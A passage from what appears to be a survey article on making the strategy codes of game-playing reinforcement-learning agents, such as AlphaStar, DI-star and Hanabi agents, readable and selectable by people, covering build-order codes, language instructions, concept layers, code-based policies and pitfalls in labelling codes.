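3. Assimilator
4. Gateway
5. Cybernetics Core
6. Adept
7. Adept
8. Stargate
9. Stalker
10. Stalker
11. Shield Battery
12. Stalker
13. Oracle
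14. Stalker
15. Stalker
16. Shield Battery

The Oracle is a fast aircraft that players use to raid the opponent's workers, and only a Stargate can produce it. If an agent leaves out the Stargate and the Oracle, 14 of the 16 items still match and the edit distance is just 2, but a player would say the agent hadn't carried out the plan at all. Edit distance counts every item equally, even though a human reader pays most attention to the one or two that reveal the strategy.

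Huang and colleagues changed the reward for some of their agents so that they earn credit for each correct item only up to the first mistake. An agent that skips the Stargate gets credit for seven items and nothing for the remaining nine. A second change to the training makes the agent more likely to build the item it got wrong. The researchers compared this new training with AlphaStar's reward on six build orders that the main agent had followed badly. They measured how often the agent built the last item correctly once it had built all the earlier ones. The rate was zero for all six build orders with AlphaStar's reward and ranged from 50% to 80% with the new training.

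These figures are a large improvement, but they apply to one item at a time. If an agent gets each of 20 items right 90% of the time after getting the earlier ones right, it completes the whole list in 0.9²⁰ ≈ 12% of games. A user might not mind a missing Shield Battery, so the 12% figure probably understates how often the agent carries out the general plan. A better measure for users would give more weight to the items players use to identify the strategy.

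### People who pick a strategy by name

Researchers have selected codes by name, mainly to create opponents. Vinyals and colleagues hand-picked interesting strategies, including the cannon rush and early aircraft, for the 17 agents in AlphaStar's tests. They gave each agent a fixed z and trained it to play that way. Huang and colleagues used the same method to make opponents with names like "Void Ray push" and "Disruptor push".

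Wang, Song and colleagues call a similar technique "agent branching". They copy the current main agent and continue training the copy with one z, or a small set of them. They used it for the reaper rush, an early attack common among human players that agents had great difficulty discovering from wins and losses alone. By practising against these specialised copies, the main agent learned to defend against reaper rushes, including those by people.

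In these cases a person reads a code, chooses it for its meaning and gets an agent that specialises in it. However, each choice requires further training; the person isn't changing z during a match to make the same network play differently.

The name also doesn't guarantee that the agent plays the strategy as well as people do. AlphaStar's main agents became steadily better against the 17 named opponents, but Huang and colleagues found recordings in which Grandmasters, players in the game's top division, easily beat AlphaStar with a cannon rush. Either the named opponents' cannon rush was weaker than the human one, or AlphaStar was weak against this strategy despite doing well against the group as a whole.

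DI-star, an open-source StarCraft II agent, comes closer to giving ordinary users a choice. SenseTime, the company that announced it, describes its level as comparable to that of professional players. The project's instructions, reproduced by Ecosyste.ms, offer several versions of the agent for download:

| Model | Described style |
|---|---|
| Abathur | Likes playing Mutalisks, a flying unit |
| Brakk | Likes an early attack with Zerglings and Banelings |
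| Dehaka | Likes playing Roaches and Ravagers |
| Zagara | Likes an early attack with Roaches |

A user can choose a sparring partner from these descriptions and play against it at home. But the names belong to separate networks, and the playing instructions don't include an option for picking a z. The descriptions, like the codes, are in terms of units and early attacks, which suggests that players want to choose at this level.

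Training that rewards only winning can make a network ignore its code. Separate networks avoid this problem because they have no code. Han and colleagues also turned to separate networks when they needed more variety. They trained six copies of the imitating agent further, each on replays that featured a particular unit or strategy, such as Mutalisks or an attack with workers. Unit counts showed that the copies played differently. However, this approach needs another network for every style, and nobody can switch or blend styles in the middle of a game.

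### Where the archive runs out

These agents needed between about 105,000 and 971,000 replays. An experiment by Wang, Song and colleagues suggests that an agent can learn to play from far fewer. Under the same training settings, a network trained on 4,638 replays and one trained on all 105,034 each won slightly more than 70% of games against a built-in opponent at their peak. If the researchers are right that their agent followed its codes imperfectly because it had too little data, the large archive matters more for the range of codes than for basic competence.

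Most games have no archive of human replays. For example, no large collection of human games exists for the three-against-three simulator that Yang and colleagues used. Vinyals and colleagues also note that they needed knowledge of StarCraft to decide what z should record. For a new game, somebody would have to find out which facts about a match identify a strategy, as build orders do in StarCraft.

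An archive also contains mostly popular strategies, so codes drawn at random from it will be mostly popular too. To include unusual strategies, Huang and colleagues sorted the codes from 120,938 replays into groups with similar build orders and drew equally from each group, ending up with 193 codes. But the agent has the fewest human examples to imitate for these unusual strategies.

A code taken from human replays leaves out strategies that people don't play. In an exhibition match, SCC beat a professional player with large numbers of Vikings, aircraft that can land and fight on the ground. People seldom used this strategy, though some players adopted it afterwards. A code taken from earlier replays would have contained little or nothing like it. Diego Schwimer, a professional who advised the AlphaStar team, called AlphaStar's strategies and style "entirely its own", even though it had started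 by imitating people.

The format of z doesn't cause this gap, because a program could extract a build order and a list of units from one of SCC's own games as easily as from a human one. People could read the new code as usual, although they would have no familiar name for it and less idea of the plan behind it. Codes from an agent's own games could therefore add strategies nobody had thought of, while keeping the readable items.

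Human codes can also suit a new opponent badly, because the cumulative statistics cover a whole game, including the player's reactions to the original opponent. Suppose a Zerg player built Hydralisks because they can shoot flying units and the opponent had Mutalisks, which fly. The z from that game includes the Hydralisks but not the reason for them. An agent that follows it can earn a reward for building Hydralisks even when the next opponent has no flying units.

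Agents without a code can avoid this mistake. With z set to zero, TStarBot-X's main agent built many Hydralisks against Mutalisks, and more Overseers, which detect hidden units, against burrowing Lurkers. In SCC's league, agents using different codes won between 35% and 65% of their games against the main agent playing without one. Some of that range must reflect how well the agents could execute each code, but it shows that a user's choice of code could lose games.

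Huang and colleagues made agents more responsive by training a network to predict what the opponent was building out of sight. They tested this on a reimplementation of AlphaStar against four fixed strategies. With the predictions, the agent's win rate rose from 22% to 52% against one strategy based on Stalkers, and by 6 to 10 percentage points against the other three. The agent also varied its first advanced building more from one opponent to another. A user who fixes the build order in advance gives up some of this flexibility, unless the agent has learned when to depart from it. But if the agent does depart, the build order becomes a less reliable guide to what it will build.

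Codes taken from human replays may also fail to carry over to new maps. Wang, Song and colleagues took the codes they used in reinforcement learning only from games between two Terran players on a map called Triton. The trained agent won at least 96 of 100 games against the built-in opponents on a map it had never played. This is good evidence that its general skill carried over, but not that the codes did, because an agent can beat those opponents without following a particular human plan. TStarBot-X's coordinates are even more closely tied to one map, since a position beside the opponent's base on one map may be far from any base on another.

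Finally, the game changes after the replays are recorded. DI-star's developers trained their models on replays from versions 4.8.2 to 4.9.3 and chose version 4.10.0 for playing against them, because later changes to the game had a large effect on performance. An old build order is just as easy to read after such an update, but the strategy it describes may no longer work.

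## Can codes be tied to words while the policy is being trained?

AlphaStar's code lists what to build, but people usually describe a plan in words, such as "press high" or "attack early from the air". Several research groups use words like these while training the policy. Most of their methods need no large archive of human games, and they could produce a policy that a person can direct by typing or speaking.

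However, a network can take a sentence as input with little or no effect on how it plays. Suppose a team presses in 60% of the opponents' possessions when a coach types "press high" and in 55% when the coach types "sit back". The change of instruction accounts for only five percentage points. To find out whether a policy follows its instructions, researchers have to change the words, keep everything else the same and count how often the behaviour they refer to occurs.

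### An instruction that settles a convention

Hu and Sadigh (2023), in *Language Instructed Reinforcement Learning for Human-AI Coordination*, use an instruction to decide which of several equally good strategies an agent learns. Their simplest example is a game for two players, Alice and Bob, with five balls. Alice can see which balls are worth 1 and which are worth −1, but Bob can't. Alice says a number, and Bob either takes a ball or ends the game. Each ball he takes goes back on the table with a value of −1.

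A person would expect Bob to take the ball that Alice names, and to stop when she repeats herself. But the pair can score just as well if "3" means ball 5, as long as both use the same system. Ordinary reinforcement learning produced different systems with different random seeds. All of them scored perfectly, but none was easy for a newcomer to guess. When training included the instruction "I should select the same number as my partner", the pair learned the intuitive system in all ten runs.

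The main experiment uses Hanabi, a cooperative card game. In the two-player version, each player holds five cards and can see the partner's cards but not their own. Together they have to play the cards of each of five colours in order from 1 to 5, for a maximum of 25 points. Three wrong plays end the game with a score of zero. A player can use a turn to give a hint, which points out all of the partner's cards of one colour or one rank. Hints are scarce, so experienced players give them a second meaning. In one common convention, a colour hint means "play this card" and a rank hint means "keep this card". The opposite convention works equally well, as long as both players use it.

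Before training, a language model answers a long list of yes-or-no questions. Each one gives the instruction and the partner's last move, and asks whether the agent should make a particular move. A formula turns the answers into a probability p(a) for each action a. During training, the agent normally picks the action with the highest value of

Q(a) + λ log p(a),

where Q(a) is its current estimate of the reward to come and λ is the weight of the instruction. In the version that people later played with, λ starts at 0.15, which makes an approved action worth 0.15 more than a disapproved one. The weight halves at regular intervals and ends below 0.01. The instruction therefore works mainly as a tie-breaker early in training. It cost the agents almost nothing, since they scored 23.8 and 23.9 points when playing with copies of themselves, compared with 24.0 for agents without an instruction.

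Hu and Sadigh measured whether the agents followed their instructions. In 1,000 games, the instructed agents mostly gave the kind of hint, colour or rank, that their instruction named. Hu and Sadigh also checked what an agent knew about each card it played, because the hints might not have had their intended meaning if the partner responded by playing an unrelated card. The instructed agents relied much more on the kind of hint named in their instruction than the uninstructed agent, which used a mixture.

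Hanabi is a favourable case, though. Once both partners use colour hints to mean "play", either would lose points by abandoning the convention, so it can survive after the bonus shrinks. In StarCraft, building aircraft as ordered may be worse than building ground units, in which case the bonus and the reward for winning would favour different choices. TStarBot-X's agent gradually stopped following its codes under that kind of conflict. Both Hanabi instructions describe good play, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when following an instruction lowers the score.

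### Does it help to know the instruction?

Ten people each played three games of Hanabi in random order, one with the agent without an instruction, one with the colour agent and one with the rank agent. Each person saw the instruction for only one of the last two agents. A lost game scores zero, so the average score for the games that weren't lost can be calculated from the published figures.

| Partner | Average score | Games lost | Average in games not lost |
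|---|---|---|---|
| No instruction in training | 9.8 | 5 of 10 | 19.6 |
| Instruction in training, hidden from the person | 7.8 | 6 of 10 | 19.5 |
| Instruction in training, shown to the person | 18.7 | 1 of 10 | 20.8 |

The second and third rows involve the same two agents, so the difference of almost 11 points comes from what the people knew. The effect is clear even with ten participants, because the standard errors are about 3 and 2 points. People who knew the instruction scored only slightly more in the games they completed. Nearly all of the difference arose because they rarely misread a hint badly enough to lose.

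This experiment is direct evidence that words can help a person work with a learned policy, and it includes the comparison group that most claims about named codes lack. It also shows that training with words isn't enough by itself, since people did no better with the instructed agents than with the ordinary one when they didn't see the instruction. But people were never given a written description of the ordinary agent's habits, so we can't tell how much of the benefit required the instruction during training.

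Participants also rated the match between the agent's strategy and its instruction at 6 out of 7 on average. The counts of hints and cards are better evidence of that match, because people who have just read a description may see what they expect.

The instruction cannot serve as a code that a person changes during play, because each instruction requires its own training run. Hu and Sadigh tried adding the language model's preferences to an agent already trained without an instruction. The more weight they gave these preferences, the worse the agent played with copies of itself. Its score with a colour partner rose from 21.86 to 22.04 at best, and with a rank partner from 21.13 to 21.30. They considered these gains too small to be useful.

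### Orders during a StarCraft match

*Adaptive Command* (Ma, Xu and colleagues, 2025) lets a StarCraft II player give spoken orders during the match. A language model receives the order and a summary of the game, then proposes a plan. If the player agrees, the system changes the settings of a behaviour tree, a hierarchy of hand-written rules that controls the units. In the paper's example, a player asks for a "sky army style" and the model suggests two flying units, Mutalisks and Corruptors. The player can still use the mouse and keyboard.

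This method doesn't train a game-playing network, so there is no network that could learn to ignore its code. A player that follows a rule to build Mutalisks will keep building them even if this loses the match. However, the player is weaker and less flexible, and Ma and colleagues acknowledge that the behaviour tree may limit performance.

Twelve people, from novices to players in the top division, each played three games with the system and three without it, against one of the game's built-in opponents. Ma and colleagues report that novices benefited in particular. Members of the research team also rated how well the system followed orders from 1 to 5, where 5 meant that it understood the order perfectly and made the right adjustments. This scale combines understanding an order with carrying it out, but the system may do only the first. For example, the language model may understand "sky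 army" and change the right setting while the rules still fail to produce enough aircraft in time. Counting the units built after each order would have tested more directly whether the system followed it. Win rates don't help much either, because they also depend on how well the person played.

*TacticCraft* (2025) instead ties words to an already trained network, the open-source agent DI-star, by adding small modules that take a "tactic tensor" as an extra input. The tensor lists probabilities for tactical types that the researchers defined beforehand. A language model assigned these probabilities to replays by strong players, and the modules learned from the labeled replays.

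This design gives the input a meaning during training, but that meaning depends on how the language model applied the label. If it labelled every game with many early Zerglings as an early attack, including those in which the Zerglings stayed at home to defend, the setting "early attack" would sometimes produce a defence. Experienced players could check a sample of the labels to estimate how often such mislabelling happens. The finished agent would also need testing, because a network trained on accurate labels can still respond to them weakly.

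### Sentences that pass through a list of codes

In both StarCraft systems, people decide in advance which plans the words can select. *LISA* (Garg, Vaidyanath and colleagues, 2022) instead lets a short list of codes form during training and uses sentences to give them meaning. The researchers tested the method in a grid world and on a simulated robot arm that can move a drawer, a faucet and two mugs. These tasks are far simpler than a strategy game, but people also tried to choose the learned codes by name, which is rare in such experiments.

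1. A network called the skill predictor reads the instruction and the recent observations, and produces a vector.
2. The program replaces this vector with the nearest entry in a codebook, which holds 20 vectors for the robot arm. The codebook entries adjust during training.
3. The policy receives the chosen entry and the recent observations, but never the sentence.
4. After ten time steps, the skill predictor chooses again.

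The whole system learns to imitate recorded behaviour paired with written instructions, but nobody marks which part of a recording belongs to which part of a sentence. The policy can't read the instruction, so all its information about the task comes through one of 20 codes, chosen every ten steps. Each choice conveys at most log₂ 20 ≈ 4.3 bits, which forces the codes to carry the information that matters for the task.

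To find out what the codes mean, Garg and colleagues ran the system on test instructions and linked every word of each instruction to every code the system used while carrying it out. If an instruction asks the robot arm to close the drawer and turn the faucet, the code for the drawer also gets linked to the word "faucet". The researchers note that this makes the results noisy. The associations were clear for the robot arm, where different tasks use mostly different words, but less clear in the grid world, where instructions reuse the same few words.

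A strong association shows only which sentences lead to a code, not what the code makes the arm do, so Garg and colleagues held single codes fixed for whole episodes. Code 14, which was associated with words about closing the drawer, reliably closed it from different starting positions. The paper calls code 4 "turn faucet left", but the success rates for ordinary instructions are a reason for caution.

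| Instruction | Success with codes | Success when the policy reads the sentence directly |
|---|---|---|
| Close drawer | 100% | 10% |
| Open drawer | 20% | 60% |
| Turn faucet left | 0% | 0% |
| Turn faucet right | 30% | 0% |
| Move black mug right | 60% | 20% |
| Move white mug down | 30% | 0% |

The system accepted the instruction to turn the faucet left but never carried it out in these tests. Code 4 may have worked in another trained copy, or it may move the arm to the faucet without completing the turn. Either way, a code can be linked to the right words without producing the result they describe.

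Small changes of wording also lowered the average success rate, from 40% for the original instructions to 20% when both the noun and the verb were new, as in "shut container" for "close drawer", and to 27% for people's own rephrasings. The codes also seem to stand for whole tasks rather than for separate ideas. Garg and colleagues had hoped that the system would combine its knowledge of colours and directions to follow new instructions like "move white mug right", but they didn't observe this.

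In the most relevant experiment, people chose the codes instead of the trained skill predictor. To close the drawer and turn the faucet right, they read the words linked to each code, then ran code 14 and code 2 for 20 steps each. One attempt succeeded, but in another the arm closed the drawer and then pulled it open again on its way to turning the faucet. Choosing codes by hand worked less well than using the predictor, though the paper gives no success rate for hand-chosen codes. The researchers explain that a code depends on both the instruction and what has happened so far, and that people can interpret only the words. A coach who picks a discovered code outside its usual situations has the same problem, so tying codes to language doesn't remove it.

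### Named facts inside the policy

Words can also enter later, inside the network. Zabounidis, Campbell and colleagues (2023), in *Concept Learning for Interpretable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, trained a team of robots to defend a goal in a game of tag against scripted attackers, which move along the left side, along the right side or in random directions.

One layer of the defenders' network has to estimate five named concepts. "Range" is whether an opponent is close enough to tag, "Target" is which opponent to chase, and "Orientation" and "Position" describe where the opponents are. The fifth, "Strategy", is the script the attackers are following. A program supplies the correct values during training, which penalizes the network for wrong estimates as well as for failures in the game. In the strictest version, the rest of the network receives only these five estimates. In simulated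 games of two against two, this version won 83% of the time, compared with 19% for a network without concepts.

A person can overwrite the estimates while the policy runs. When Zabounidis and colleagues fixed "Strategy" at "left" in three-against-three games, the defenders moved left to intercept, and when they fixed it at "right", the defenders moved right. They averaged the movement over 100 games for each setting. Claims about a named setting need this kind of test.

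However, the name describes the other team's plan. Setting it to "left" makes the defenders act as though the attackers were coming from the left, and if the attackers are on the right, the defenders go to the wrong place. A coach could use this to shift the defence, but not to choose between, say, cautious and aggressive defending.

Correcting the estimates had more complicated effects. In tests on two-against-two games, a program replaced some or all of the estimates with the true values.

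| Corrected concepts | Games won in simulation | Games won with real robots |
|---|---|---|
| None | 83% | 25% |
| Range, Strategy and Target | 84% | 20% |
| Orientation and Position | 78% | 80% |
| All except Strategy | 81% | 60% |
| All five | 84% | 95% |

The real robots moved differently from the simulated ones, so the network's uncorrected estimates of the concepts were often wrong. Correcting all five concepts almost solved the problem. But the robots won only 12 of 20 games (60%) with four concepts corrected, compared with 16 of 20 (80%) with two, even though every correction was accurate. The researchers suggest that correcting "Range" and "Target" made the network's estimate of "Strategy" worse. With so few games, chance could account for much of the gap. Still, the later part of the network learned to use the five values together, so setting only some of them can create a combination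 that it handles badly.

A layer that names the defenders' own plan would be harder to train. A program can look up where the attackers are and which script they follow, but someone has to judge whether the defenders are "pressing" at a given moment before a network can learn to do so.

### Labels from people who watch the training

Hussonnois and colleagues have people make such judgements while the policy is learning. Their method, Semantically Relevant Skill Discovery (SRSD), reserves part of the code for a named category. In their tests with walking and running robots, the code z has 32 numbers. The last four are a one-hot vector that specifies one of four named kinds of behaviour, such as running forwards. The other 28 are random and produce variety within the category.

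The policy first explores with rewards for reaching new states and for behaving distinctly under different codes. A person then watches short clips and either assigns each one to a category or marks it as irrelevant. A network called the semantic predictor learns from these labels to recognise the categories. The policy receives an additional reward,

r = log p(c|s,a),

where c is the requested category and p is the probability that the predictor gives it, based on the state s and the action a. The weight of this reward grows as labels come in.

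The formula resembles DIAYN's reward, but the predictor learns from people's labels instead of the policy's own codes. The policy therefore gets no reward for drifting left under the code for "press" unless the predictor has learned from the labels to count that as pressing. The policy could still find behaviour that the predictor wrongly counts as pressing, which is one reason to keep collecting labels during training.

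Labeling clips by name is also more efficient than asking people which of two clips they prefer, as some earlier methods do. Suppose half of all clips show nothing relevant and the other half are split evenly among 16 categories. A label then identifies a relevant category half the time. A comparison meant to teach one chosen category is useful only if the first clip shows that category and the second doesn't, which happens about 3% of the time: (0.5/16) × (1 − 0.5/16) ≈ 0.03.

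The evidence comes from navigation and robot locomotion, not from games, and most of it involves no people. In the main tests, a program derived 1,400 labels from the task rewards. In the navigation test, Hussonnois and colleagues sampled 1,000 skills and checked whether each went to the part of the room that matched its category. SRSD covered up to 16 areas fairly evenly, while the preference-based method had trouble with only four.

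The one trial with human labels used the navigation task with four categories. The researchers themselves gave 400 labels in about 20 minutes, roughly one every three seconds. They could work this fast because each clip was a single picture of a path across a room. Someone labelling counter-attacks would have to watch the play develop, and a clip of 25 time steps might be too short to show a counter-attack.

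The human labels disagreed with the simulated ones in 30% of cases, though people were not necessarily wrong in all of them. The program rejected paths that ended just outside a target area, while people often accepted them. The disagreement suggests that the simulated labels in the main tests are a rough substitute for human judgement. The skills learned from the two kinds of label looked alike to the researchers. In separate tests with deliberate errors, 10% wrong labels did some harm and more than 50% did a great deal, at least before further training on a specific task.

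Even if the named part works perfectly, the person controls only the category. The code for "run" produces running, but the remaining 28 numbers determine what kind of running, and they have no more meaning than ordinary discovered codes.

*COLLIE* (Luan, Mu and colleagues, 2026) needs less feedback. In most of its tests on simulated robots, a program standing in for a teacher labelled 40 clips as good, neutral or bad, and even ten labels had some effect. The method extends each label to similar states and rewards the policy more for exploring near the good ones. This steers all the skills towards behaviour that people want, but it doesn't name any individual code.

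### Strategies that nobody thought to name

Words can exclude the unforeseen strategies that make emergent codes attractive, though how they do so depends on where the words enter.

An instruction covers only part of the play, so the agents have to learn the rest. The one for the game with the five balls doesn't mention stopping, and the language model couldn't work out by itself when Bob should stop. The pair still learned that a repeated number means "stop". The instruction does rule out rival conventions, such as the ordinary Hanabi agent's mixture of colour and rank hints, which has no short name and which nobody would have asked for.

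A fixed list of plans is more restrictive. If a replay in *TacticCraft* contains a strategy that fits none of the predefined types, the language model still has to describe it as a mixture of them. The system of Ma and colleagues can only recombine what its rules contain. Garg and colleagues don't need a list, so one of their codes could capture a habit that no instruction mentions. To find it, someone would have to hold each code fixed and watch what the policy does. But the policy learns by imitation, so it is unlikely to produce behaviour that is absent from the recordings.

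The concept layer limits what the defenders can notice, not what they can do. They can still learn a plan that has no name, but all five concepts describe the opponents, so a plan that depends on a teammate's position would be hard to learn. Zabounidis and colleagues also built a version that passes extra, unnamed information around the layer. It used only three of the concepts, won 51% of its simulated two-against-two games, and varied greatly between training runs. Interventions are probably less reliable in this version, because a person can't correct the unnamed information.

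SRSD's labelling program lets people add a category when they see a new strategy, but the method may filter out clips of new strategies before anyone sees them. Relevant behaviour can be rare. When the researchers picked clips at random, only 2% of the labels for a one-legged hopping robot were for relevant categories. They therefore used the predictor to discard clips it classified as irrelevant. This saves a lot of effort, but the predictor is likely to classify an original strategy as irrelevant if it has never had a label for it. Using a small share of the labels on randomly chosen clips would give people a chance to notice such strategies.

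Hussonnois and colleagues acknowledge that their method learns only skills that are meaningful to people, and consider this desirable when the aim is to avoid unwanted behaviour. This restriction is reasonable for a robot that might damage itself, but it is a bigger drawback in a strategy game, where it could rule out discoveries like SCC's use of Vikings.

### Policies written as programs

People can also read a strategy that has no name if the policy is a program. *Code-Space Response Oracles* (Hennes, Li and colleagues, 2026) replaces the neural network with Python code that a language model writes. The method begins with one simple program. In each round, it calculates a mixture of the existing programs that none of them can beat, and prompts the language model to write a new program that does well against this mixture. The model receives the opponents' source code or a summary of it,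 and in most versions it revises its program after seeing the results. The new program joins the collection, and the process repeats for 20 rounds.

This system produces a set of separate programs, each with a probability of being used, and has no code z. A person can select a strategy by choosing which program to run, and can change it by editing a line of that program. Choosing a program is like setting a one-hot code, except that the person can read what each choice contains.

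One of the programs plays a small version of poker for 100 hands against the same opponent. It estimates the value of a raise roughly as

f · P + (1 − f) · V,

where f is the estimated chance that the opponent will fold, P is the money already in the pot, and V is the expected gain or loss if the opponent calls. A reader can work out from this what the program will do. Against an opponent who never folds, f approaches 0 and only V matters, so the program raises with strong hands and stops bluffing. Against one who always folds, f approaches 1 and the program bluffs whatever cards it holds. Nobody needs a name like "adaptive bluffer" to make these predictions.

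Readable code doesn't always make behaviour predictable, however. The best program for repeated rock-paper-scissors combines 32 methods of guessing the opponent's next move. It weights each method's vote by the fifth power of its recent score, so a method that scores 20% higher gets about 1.2⁵ ≈ 2.5 times the weight. It also estimates how the opponent is predicting the program's moves. Each part has a comment that explains it, but a person would have to keep track of all 32 methods at once to predict the program's next move, so someone who can explain how it works might still predict its moves no better than a spectator.

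Hennes and colleagues show that the programs are readable by giving their own explanations of them, and they report no test in which other people predict or choose a program's play. A language model also wrote the comments, which can be wrong about the code beneath them. But a reader can compare the comments and the code line by line, which nobody can do with an instruction and a network's weights.

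Being readable didn't make the programs weaker. In the poker game, the best version lost an average of 4.4 points in its worst match-up, while neural networks trained in a similar loop lost 58.4. The language model's training data probably included strategies for such well-known games, and the programs that Hennes and colleagues describe combine familiar ideas such as bluffing and pattern matching. A program could still contain a combination that nobody has tried, and people could study it. It's unclear whether the method would work for StarCraft, because the language model would first need a usable description of a huge game state and of the opponents' strategies.

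## Can reliable names be attached to codes after training?

The simplest way to name codes like those of HSD is to have an expert watch clips of each one. An expert can recognise a purpose that a list of events wouldn't show, such as luring an enemy away, but the name depends heavily on which clips the expert watches. Counting events under each code, as Yang and colleagues did, uses every recorded game but misses whatever the analyst didn't think to count.

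A vision-language model can also write the label, as Rho and colleagues did with clips of skills. The model can describe hundreds of clips of the same code, so researchers can check how many of the descriptions agree. But if the same model later decides whether the label fits new clips, a high score may only mean that the model is consistent with itself, so people have to check any labels that are meant for people to use.

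### Describing play with formulas

Sequeira, Elenius and colleagues (2022), in *A Framework for Understanding and Visualizing Strategies of RL Agents*, use a program to derive descriptions from recorded matches. They tested it on a StarCraft II battle in which the agent must destroy the enemy's Command Center. Along the way, the agent can attack smaller enemy sites, including a Starport that, if captured, gives it aircraft that no enemy unit in the battle can shoot down. The researchers recorded 1,000 matches by each of three agents: one that follows rules they wrote, one trained with reinforcement learning, and one that acts at random.

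1. The program describes every moment of a match by 51 features, such as whether the enemy has a Starport or whether the agent's ground units are targeting the Command Center.
2. A clustering algorithm sorts each agent's matches into groups with similar features and similar sequences of actions. It found four groups for the rule-following agent and four for the learned one.
3. For each group, the program tries out a large number of formulas. Some have the form "at some point C is true, and for the next d steps the agent does A at least a share r of the time". Others have the form "the agent does A until G is true".
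4. It ranks the formulas by how much better they fit the group than they fit the random agent.

If a formula is true of a share p of the group's matches and a share q of the random agent's, its score is

D = p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q)).

In one group, the enemy had no Starport at some point in 72% of the matches, compared with 54% for the random agent, which gives a score of 0.07. In another group, the agent had aircraft at some point in every match, compared with 5% for the random agent, which gives a score of about 3. Getting aircraft is therefore much more likely to be part of a strategy than the enemy's lack of a Starport.

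The rule-following agent is a good check because the researchers knew its strategy. In one group of its matches, it captured the Starport and then attacked the Command Center from the air while the ground units stayed in place. The program's formulas described exactly this and held in every match of the group. The program's descriptions of the learned agent were less consistent. That agent destroyed the Command Center in 13% of its matches, compared with 52% for the rule-following agent. However, Sequeira and colleagues had the rule-following agent's rules in mind when they chose the features, so the vocabulary suited that agent better than it would suit one with an unforeseen strategy.

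A conditioned policy's matches are already grouped by code, but clustering can still help within each group. If the matches played under code 2 fall into two clearly different clusters, one name probably won't be enough.

### Turning names into instructions

*ExRole* applies labels to teams of three language-model agents, which take turns searching documents to answer questions that require several facts. The method summarises each agent's behaviour up to a given turn in 30 statistics, such as how often it has searched or answered. A network compresses these summaries, a clustering algorithm groups them, and a scoring rule gives each cluster a name from a fixed list (Researcher, Coordinator, Verifier or Analyst). A cluster with many early searches tends to be named "Researcher", and one with late, well-supported answers tends to be named "Verifier". Each name comes with a written instruction,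 which an agent receives in new episodes while training continues.

The rule gives every cluster a different name where it can. This makes a tidy menu, but two nearly identical clusters would also get different names.

The roles were tested by moving them between agents and changing the order of the agents' turns. Researchers searched on 96.6% of their turns, Analysts on 85.8% and Verifiers on 61.3%, and each role led to much the same behaviour whichever agent had it. The roles are therefore selectable, but their names may not have described the original clusters well. A language model can follow an instruction to verify answers even if the cluster behind the instruction had little to do with verifying. Once a label becomes an instruction during training, it works as a grounded code.

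Comparing the roles with wrong roles is more informative. The table gives the percentage of questions that teams answered exactly right in three question sets.

| Team | MuSiQue | 2WikiMultiHopQA | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roles from clusters | 31.5 | 49.0 | 30.0 |
| The same roles, shuffled | 8.5 | 42.3 | 33.5 |
| Random roles | 16.5 | 36.0 | 34.5 |
| Hand-written roles | 13.0 | 31.5 | 33.0 |
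| No roles | 20.0 | 38.0 | 33.5 |

The roles from clusters did clearly best on the first two sets and worst on HotpotQA, where the agents had to search all of Wikipedia. On 2WikiMultiHopQA, even shuffled roles beat no roles, so some of the benefit there doesn't depend on getting the roles right. The gain was smaller in a separate experiment on MuSiQue. The full method scored 30.0%, a version without the cluster roles 26.5%, and a version that also lacked extra credit for useful turns 29.0%. Each version was trained once and scored on 200 questions, so a difference of one point is two questions.

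### How a label goes wrong

People often use the clearest examples to work out what something means, and the best evidence that this misleads them comes from research on language. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) studied a network that represents each sentence by 768 numbers, each the activity of one artificial neuron. They looked for the sentences that activated a given neuron most strongly. For neuron 221, the top sentences from a collection of online questions were about the meaning of songs. The top sentences from Wikipedia began with dates, and those from novels described characters taking things out of pockets and bags. Someone who looked at only one collection would have named the neuron with confidence.

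The researchers also asked two people to look for patterns in sets of ten sentences, without telling them how the sentences were chosen. Both people found a pattern in 80% of the sets that activated a neuron most strongly, but in only 14% of the random sets. But they also both found one in 82% of the sets that scored highest on a random mixture of the 768 numbers. BERT gives similar sentences similar numbers, so the sentences that score highest on any measure tend to resemble one another. A clear theme among a neuron's strongest examples is therefore weak evidence that the neuron represents that theme.

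This could easily happen with games. If a discriminator is most certain about code 3 during corner kicks, the ten "clearest" clips will all show corner kicks, and the label will describe corner kicks regardless of what the code does in the rest of the match. Clips drawn at random from games against several opponents are duller but less likely to mislead. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) similarly argues for drawing examples from several collections of text, but adds that a neuron's strongest examples may still all come from one collection.

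*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) attributes the BERT result to neurons that each carry several meanings. Some neurons may have no name at all. *Investigating the Encoding of Words in BERT's Neurons using Feature Textualization* (2023) computed the artificial input that would activate a neuron most and compared it with real words. The inputs for single neurons generally matched no word, but an input computed jointly for 250 to 450 neurons came close to one. Strategy codes could likewise be nameable only in combination, as when several HSD players press together.

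A label can also be true of only some of the matches it is meant to describe. For one group of the rule-following agent's matches, the top-ranked formula was that ground units attack the Command Center until it is destroyed, but this happened in only 39% of them. The same formula ranked first for a second group, where it held in 71% of matches. Two groups can share a label because the program compares each group with the random agent, not with the other groups. Somebody choosing between codes 1 and 2 needs to know how they differ, so a program that names codes for a menu should score each name by how well it distinguishes its code from the others.

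A label can look right even when it describes the wrong group. One group of the learned agent's matches contained two matches, and another contained 205. In a group of two, the share of matches for which a formula is true must be 0%, 50% or 100%, but the published table gives 96% and 85% for the group that supposedly has two. Sequeira and colleagues seem to have swapped the numbers of the two groups. They still judged the formulas listed for the group of 205, which probably came from the two matches, to be consistent with what they had seen in the replays. People with an explanation in mind can fit many descriptions to it, so whoever writes the labels shouldn't also check them.

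Finally, a label may hold in one context and fail in another. ROMA's roles seem to reflect position early in a battle and health later. Suppose "pressing" fits 95% of a code's clips against teams that pass short and 45% against teams that kick the ball long. With equal numbers of each, the average is 70%, which is 25 points too low for the first kind of opponent and 25 points too high for the second. Testers should therefore report results separately for different opponents, teammates and phases of the game.

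Names can also stop being accurate after retraining. *ExRole* repeated the clustering with three random seeds on the same 323 records and compared the results using the adjusted Rand index, which is about 0 for chance agreement and 1 for identical groups. The values ranged from 0.61 to 0.85, so some behaviour changed groups between runs. A newly trained policy also produces new data, so its codes need new labels, or at least a new test of the old ones.

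### A test in four steps

Poupart and colleagues point out that there are no ground-truth explanations of a trained network to compare a new explanation with, and they call for standard ways of evaluating such explanations, including on unfamiliar situations. For strategy codes, researchers can test the names by what people are able to do with them:

1. **Write the labels.** Researchers record games in which they assign the codes at random, against several opponents, and put half the games aside. One group of people writes the labels from random clips of the other half.
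2. **Match them to new clips.** Different people receive the labels and clips from the games set aside. They choose a label for each clip, or "none of these".
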